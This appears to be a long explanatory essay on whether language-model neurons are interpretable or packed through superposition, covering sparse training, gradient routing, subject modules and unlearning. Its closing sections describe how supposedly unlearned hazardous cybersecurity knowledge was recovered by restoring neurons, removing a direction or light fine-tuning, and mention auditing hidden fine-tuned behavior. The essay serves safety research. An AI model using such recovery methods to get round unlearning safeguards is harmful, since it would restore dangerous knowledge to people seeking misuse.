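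*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that some researchers were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate could both be right, because knowing the main function of every neuron is very different from knowing how neurons work together.

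### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

The evidence so far mostly concerns what makes a neuron fire. But a neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to *h*. As Shone and Dunlap point out in the second part of their study, the context determines only the size and sign of that multiple.

A neuron can therefore fire on unrelated inputs and still have one effect, like the neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel. It would be polysemantic in a more damaging sense if its fixed vector combined two unrelated concepts, so that it could not signal one without the other. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

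This result is the strongest evidence against heavy packing in neurons. The toy network that computed absolute values and the constructions of Hänni and colleagues both depend on neurons that contribute to unrelated features at once. If language models relied much on such schemes, contributions with two unrelated parts should be common. Shone and Dunlap showed that this kind of packing is rare, but they did not compare small models with large ones, so we can't tell from their result whether a shortage of parameters makes it more common.

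It is also hard to reconcile with the compound-word neurons. A neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" adds the same vector each time, and if that vector helps to identify both phrases, it has two unrelated parts. The two studies used different models, and the older one found these neurons mainly in early layers. The average across all layers could be low even if mixed neurons are concentrated near the input. The compound-word neurons may also add something that the phrases have in common but that nobody has identified.

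Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, combined the two views of a neuron. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". A neuron that fires on two topics has one mode if the same earlier neurons make it fire and the same later neurons use its output in both cases.

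Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responded mainly to Colorado and had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. We would expect the rare second modes if training fitted a minor feature into a neuron that already had a major one. Such a neuron would resemble those in the toy networks that had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. But "Colorado" and "tornado" have similar spellings, so this example also fits recursive generalization.

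The team then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide from the description whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy, against random text |
| Replace the neuron's strong activity with activity predicted from the description | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activity than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of real text |

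The first of these tests is fairly easy, because a random passage seldom has anything to do with the neuron's topic. DeepTech深科技 reports a stricter test from Cammarata's essay, run on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents wrote new examples that should activate a neuron and similar examples that should not. Among the descriptions the test could evaluate, 76% of the examples meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the similar examples. A description can pass all of these tests and still omit a second function, because only the last column of a full survey of text would reveal it.

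In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised a related objection, that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The reply proposes trying nonsense, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. Unusual texts would also be a better test of packing. If training fits rare features into neurons with common jobs, ordinary text will mostly show the common jobs.

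### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero at each step, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. A neuron's influence came mostly from its strongest activations, those in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

This makes neurons easier to study but isn't evidence against superposition. Packing works only when features are sparse, so neurons in a packed network would also be mostly inactive. Interference tends to show up as many small errors, so removing weak activity might even reduce that interference.

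A more telling comparison comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the neurons by their influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activity. If *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, their measure of success is

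faithfulness = (*m*_kept − *m*_none) / (*m*_full − *m*_none)

where *m*_full is the preference of the intact model and *m*_none is the preference with every neuron fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the kept neurons do as well as the whole model. About 200 neurons came close to 1, out of some 459,000 in the model. The reverse test worked too. With just those 200 fixed at their averages, the preference fell almost to the level of *m*_none.

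Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, a tool built to undo superposition. If the neurons were tangled mixtures and the autoencoder separated them well, the list of features should have been much shorter than the list of neurons. With the best ranking method, the two lists were about equally short. Earlier work had found that neurons did much worse, partly because it had used the entries of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. Lists of those entries had to be about 100 times as long.

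This evidence favors clean neurons, at least for subject-verb agreement. But nearly every sentence needs that feature, and common, important features should get their own neurons even if the network packs the rest together. The team's other main example, in which small groups of neurons link a city to its state and the state to its capital, also uses well-known facts, and facts about an obscure chemical compound would be a harder test.

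None of these measurements varied model size to test the effect of a shortage. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, tests this effect on the number of active neurons in 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many of the most active neurons each model has to keep for each token so that loss rises by no more than 2.9%.

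In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest had 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
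| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share means that an average neuron in a small model is needed for more tokens. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, it is needed more than a third of the time, which is far too often for a neuron that detects only acids or the French subjunctive. This is evidence that scarcity gives neurons broader roles. It doesn't show whether a neuron represents one coarse concept or a mixture of unrelated ones, because either would make it needed for more tokens. To find out, someone would have to describe the neurons in small and large models of one family and judge whether the things that activate each neuron are related.

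The rising number fits the assumption of Dravid and colleagues that a larger network adds features at least as fast as it adds neurons, or at least that it adds many. The method may also explain part of the rise. Larger models have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase in loss is a smaller absolute amount for them, which makes the standard stricter. These counts are not enough to support the title's conclusion that language models are "not already clean", because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and still have a clear job for each one.

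The counts show that results from one mixture of experts may not hold for dense models. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts and left intact another expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, well below the 21.5% needed in the largest Gemma 3 model. Dense models therefore depend more on weaker activity, which Tigges and colleagues found harder to describe.

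Routing can also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If a router sends only chemistry to an expert, every neuron in it will seem to specialize in chemistry, even if it would also respond to other text. inneratom-ai checked this in two mixtures of experts. Among the tokens that the router sent them, the expert neurons were most active on only a few distinct tokens. But the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens instead, so much of the selectivity in those two models came from the sorting. This may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is handling. inneratom-ai has not run the check on that model.

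### Why a neuron with one job is not a module

A neuron that responds only to acids could be part of a chemistry module, but it isn't a module by itself. Removing the French neuron from the smallest Pythia model hardly affected how well the model predicted other text, as we would expect of a module, but the model lost only a small part of its ability to predict French.

The 200 neurons for verb agreement come closer to being a module. Without them, the model no longer preferred the right verb form. But the test measures only agreement, and to call these neurons a module, we would also need to know how much removing them harms the model's other abilities. If they detect whether a noun is plural, for instance, the model may need them for pronouns too. Han and colleagues give a better indication of modules because they used 46 tasks and measured the damage to other tasks.

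Facts are harder to isolate. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. We can therefore identify what each neuron contributes when a model recalls which company makes an acid, but some of those neurons represent the company and others represent acids in general. Removing all of them would erase much more than the one fact. This reuse of related neurons makes it hard to remove a fact cleanly, even without superposition.

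Neurons that each have exactly one job don't rule out overlapping directions either. Hoffmann and colleagues' model with 6.8 billion parameters has about 573,000 neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to an *h* with 3,584 entries. That is 160 vectors per dimension, four times the 40 in their model with 73 million parameters. Because both models have more vectors than dimensions, the vectors in each model can't all be at right angles to each other.

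Some of these vectors could be near copies, because Shone and Dunlap found that an output direction keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and neurons in different layers may contribute the same concept. The number of distinct directions is therefore smaller than the number of neurons, but nobody knows by how much. Unless it is smaller by a factor of 160, the larger model has both clean neurons and superposition. Jermyn and colleagues' networks also had both, since nearly every feature had its own neuron and there were eight features per dimension.

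## What it costs to force features apart

Comparing small models with large ones can't show that a shortage of parameters causes models to mix features, because the models also differ in what they have learned. A more direct test is to prevent a network from mixing features while keeping its size fixed. If a shortage of parameters favors mixing, the loss should rise, and it should rise less in larger networks. But a higher loss wouldn't prove superposition, because the constraint can also stop the network from reusing computations or make it harder to train.

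### An activation function that favors single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried an early version of this test by changing the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. The usual functions treat each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons, with most of it going to those with the largest inputs. If a feature activates one neuron out of four, with inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU outputs about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If an equally strong feature is spread over all four neurons, with inputs of (2, 2, 2, 2), the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the original length. SoLU therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

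In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. We would expect this penalty if the ordinary models had used superposition.

Forcing features apart was equivalent to shrinking larger models by a larger percentage, but the added loss may have been roughly constant across sizes. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, shrinking a model by 30% adds about as much loss as shrinking one ten times larger by 50%. A constant penalty could still fit the prediction that the penalty shrinks as a network gets more room, because larger models may not have more room per feature if they also learn more features.

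Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalization after SoLU to rescale the activations to a standard size, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in these models, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

The normalization may also have brought superposition back. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the normalization can enlarge it again. The people in the blinded tests looked at the activations before this step, where such features are small and easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of such hidden features in their models.

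If so, the models regained their performance by going back to sharing neurons, which supports the idea that sharing is valuable. But the team had added the normalization to keep activations at a workable scale and make training easier, so some of the original performance loss may have come from poor training. The experiment doesn't show how much.

### Holding most connections at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted connections instead of neurons. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started out dense, and the team gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

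With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the vector *h*. Spreading a concept over many neurons or entries leaves fewer connections for the rest of the model. This limit resembles the penalties on connections that produced separate blocks in small networks, but here the number of connections is fixed in advance. Neurons are not scarce, because the designers can make the model wider without adding nonzero weights.

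To test whether this separated different jobs, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it. The search learned an on–off switch for every neuron and every channel through which the model reads or writes information. It froze switched-off parts at their average activity and kept as few parts as possible while still reaching a set loss on the task.

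The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models with similar training loss. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not compensate.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and a second has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head, which copies information from one token to another, then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to identify its type.

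The second neuron stores two features in opposite directions, like the opposite pairs in the toy models, and the two never occur together. Because they are closely related, this is a sensible way to represent one choice rather than an arbitrary mixture. The circuit's main components also have 41 connections to other parts of the model, only nine of which the task uses, so the circuit isn't completely separate from the rest of the network. Some parts of the circuits, but not all, responded to exactly one thing across all the training text.

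A second circuit suggests that dense models may work in similar ways. To decide how many brackets to close, a sparse model averaged the signal from open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. The sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of nonzero weights without changing the total number of weights, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the loss fell. This matches the prediction that keeping jobs apart raises the loss less when the model has more room. It also agrees with the experiment by Kong and colleagues, in which splitting neurons improved accuracy without adding nonzero weights.

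However, the wider models also had more storage, because a model can store information in the choice of which weights are nonzero. This choice can hold up to 4.7 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in ten is nonzero, and up to 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from extra storage rather than extra neurons.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. This gap is a poor measure of how much superposition is worth, because hardware handles dense matrices much more efficiently and the training method left many neurons permanently inactive. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

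Even in these models, some concepts in the harder tasks were spread over several neurons or channels that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may benefit any network, or that their models were still too narrow.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later extended the comparison to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

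### Reserving neurons for one subject

Another approach, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024), leaves the network dense but controls which text can change which neurons. During training, the gradient measures how changing each weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the text, usually 1 to allow a change and 0 to block it. A developer could let chemistry texts change only one chosen group of neurons, then delete that group later.

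Shilov and colleagues developed the version that confined a language or biology to reserved parameters. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parameters that help make the prediction | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | All | Reserved ones only |
| Labeled as general | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

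The language experiment used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each MLP layer, 64 of the 2,048 neurons were reserved for Spanish, as was one of the 32 attention heads.

Some Spanish text was unlabeled and could have changed any part of the network, but it mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish. This suggests that once part of a network handles a subject, ordinary training tends to keep using that part, even if it would not have created the division. Less Spanish leaked into the other parameters as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That fits the idea that larger networks have less need to share parameters between subjects, but all of these models were very small.

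The separation made the model somewhat worse at English than a model trained without the Spanish text. The biology experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, and training on general knowledge was 6% slower. By the Chinchilla formula, losing 6% of the compute raises a compute-optimal model's reducible loss by about 1%. Losing 30% to 50% of the parameters, the equivalent of SoLU's original penalty, would raise it by roughly 7% to 14%. Keeping one subject apart from the others therefore seems to raise loss much less than keeping all features in separate neurons.

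A stricter separation hurt performance more. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in each MLP layer into two groups to keep memorized passages apart from general patterns. Passages repeated in the training data could change only one group, the memorization neurons, and all other text could change only the other group. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before they removed any neurons. As training went on, removing the memorization neurons increasingly hurt its predictions on new text, so the general patterns had come to depend on them.

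Ghosal and colleagues concluded that a network needs some neurons that learn from all the text. This may explain why separating Spanish hurt performance less. Three quarters of the English text in that experiment was unlabeled, so the neurons reserved for Spanish also learned from most of the English. The strict version prevented the network from learning general patterns from both kinds of text in the same neurons. The resulting drop in performance is evidence that reusing those patterns helps, but it doesn't show whether the network also benefits from overlapping unrelated features.

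*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that keeps the shared neurons and adds a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source of text activates its own selection from the pool, and the selections can overlap. Details of a source tend to collect in its sink neurons because other texts interfere less with those details there during training. In this design, interference encourages specialization, as long as the network has neurons that stay inactive for most of the text.

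As predicted, raising the number of sink neurons per source from 50 to 250 increased a measure of how well the model memorized the source from about 1 to about 5.8. Turning the sink neurons off still removed the memorized text about as well as before. When the sets of sink neurons selected for different sources overlapped more, more of the details leaked into the shared neurons.

### Adding a module for each subject

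Roland and colleagues also add capacity, by giving every MLP layer a small module for each subject that a developer might want to remove. Training on text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the network only with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but the separation less complete, because the model stores more of its virology knowledge outside the module.

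The study measured lost performance with a compute ratio. A model has a ratio of 0.9 if it reaches the same loss as an ordinary model did after 90% of its training. The smallest experiment trained a model on children's stories, with a separate module for each of four topics. The model had a ratio of 0.94 on the remaining topics. Models that never trained on the removed topics had a ratio of 0.96, so most of the small shortfall came from seeing less text rather than from the modules.

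| Experiment | Parameters | Subjects kept apart | Effect on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | 26 million | Four story topics | Compute ratio of 0.94 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Training 6% slower |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp | Nearly as good as an ordinary model |
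| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Selected dual-use subjects | Small gap, close to that of models trained without the subject |

The methods and texts differ, so the table doesn't show a trend with size. Across the seven sizes in the last experiment, the harm to the remaining abilities stayed small, while the effect of removing a module grew with size. The number of modules also mattered little. In tests with 4 to 20 story topics, the compute ratio on the remaining stories stayed at about 0.88.

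A model retained some ability to predict stories on a topic after the module for that topic was switched off. Its compute ratio on the topic was then 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on the topic. Most of what a model needs to predict a story is also useful for other stories, and the module holds only what is specific to its topic. Even a successful module is therefore a small addition to a large shared network.

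These experiments show that separating subjects can reduce performance only slightly, but they are a weak test of separation under a severe shortage of parameters. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had ample capacity, with 49 million parameters for about 40 million tokens of text, though training repeated that text several times. The main network had roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and all seven model sizes were trained compute-optimally. A small, heavily overtrained model might lose much more performance if some of its neurons were reserved for one subject.

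If a model can keep virology separate from other subjects with almost no loss in performance, mixing them probably brings little benefit. Ordinary training may mix them only because nothing encourages it to keep them apart. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* cautions that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, including leaving the relevant text out of the training data.

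### Adding experts without adding computation

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts layer gives a model more parameters with almost no extra computation per token, because the layer runs only the experts with the highest scores. The router computes a score for each expert from the vector *h*, and the layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, usually weighted by their scores.

The extra experts add storage and neurons, but they don't make *h* wider. They could therefore reduce the need for polysemantic neurons without reducing the competition for directions, which could get worse if the model learns more features. Gao and colleagues suggest that using only some experts for each token might also make a network less likely to mix computations, much as sparse weights do.

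However, extra experts don't have to divide the work by subject, because the router learns whatever division lowers the loss. Developers usually also train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts, which makes it less likely that an expert will stay idle except on chemistry texts.

The evidence on actual models is mixed. inneratom-ai found that much of the selectivity of expert neurons in two models came from how the router sorts tokens. The router can group words or word fragments that appear in every subject, so an expert could be highly selective without specializing in chemistry or French. Routing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends less on the token, so context can play a larger part. But each token needs only a small share of the neurons in its chosen experts, so an expert there looks more like a collection of small detectors than a unit with one job.

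Neither result comes from removing an expert, so we can't tell whether any expert is a chemistry module. Roland and colleagues avoid the problem by using labels on the text, instead of a learned router, to choose which module to activate. This makes the division follow the subjects the developer cares about.

### Cutting a skill out of an ordinary model

Most models are trained without reserved neurons or added modules, so developers who want to remove an ability have to look for it afterwards. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and colleagues studied how to turn a large general model into a small one that keeps a single skill, by pruning the parts that the skill doesn't need. They found that skills often don't match any particular set of prunable parts, so they tried extra training that moved the desired skill into a removable set of parts while the model unlearned other skills.

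Their other experiments suggest one reason skills are hard to isolate. On an artificial task, some networks could learn a narrow skill only if they trained on a wide range of data. The narrow skill depended on simpler ones, which the networks learned from the broader data first. A network that builds one skill on another has to reuse computations, so the skills would be hard to separate even with unlimited parameters.

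Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 of the 18 facts they tested, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work. When they changed the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The remaining neurons still held enough related information to produce a plausible answer.

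New behavior also tends to reuse old neurons. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found that fine-tuning relied on functions that neurons already had, which made hidden behavior easier to find. An AI auditor correctly identified the behavior in 75% of audits when given information about the neurons, as 凤凰网 reports, and in 61% when given only the model's outputs and the main direction of change. Neurons can therefore be clear enough for an auditor to identify what a model has learned, even when no group of them is a module that could be deleted.

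In the same study, Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget something. They examined public models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, as in the usual test, some scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. For 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

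凤凰网 describes two ways knowledge stayed hidden in the models. In some models, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, any text about cybersecurity set off a disturbance that disrupted the rest of the computation. In others, the correct answer appeared partway through the layers, but later layers suppressed it. Four of the unlearning methods did this by making neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times in one case.

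Reversing small parts of these changes brought some of the knowledge back. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behavior, and some suppressed answers ranked first again. For two other methods, they removed a single direction from the model's internal activity, which raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

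Other tests also suggest that models retain information they were trained to forget. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which different questions and strategic prompts recovered information that had seemed gone. In an earlier experiment by Deeb and Roger, also described by 凤凰网, fine-tuning a model on some of the forgotten facts restored its accuracy on other forgotten facts to 88% of the original level. The model could not have worked out those other facts from the ones used in fine-tuning, so it must still have stored them.

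These failures are weak evidence that superposition makes knowledge impossible to remove. Unlearning methods usually reward a model for doing badly on certain texts, and a model can do that more easily by blocking answers than by erasing every fact. It could block answers even if it stored all its cybersecurity knowledge in one module.

Removing knowledge is more effective when training has kept it separate from the start. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the parameters reserved for biology, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to match an ordinary model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 million to 92 million, so deleting the reserved parameters left about as little biology knowledge as never teaching it.
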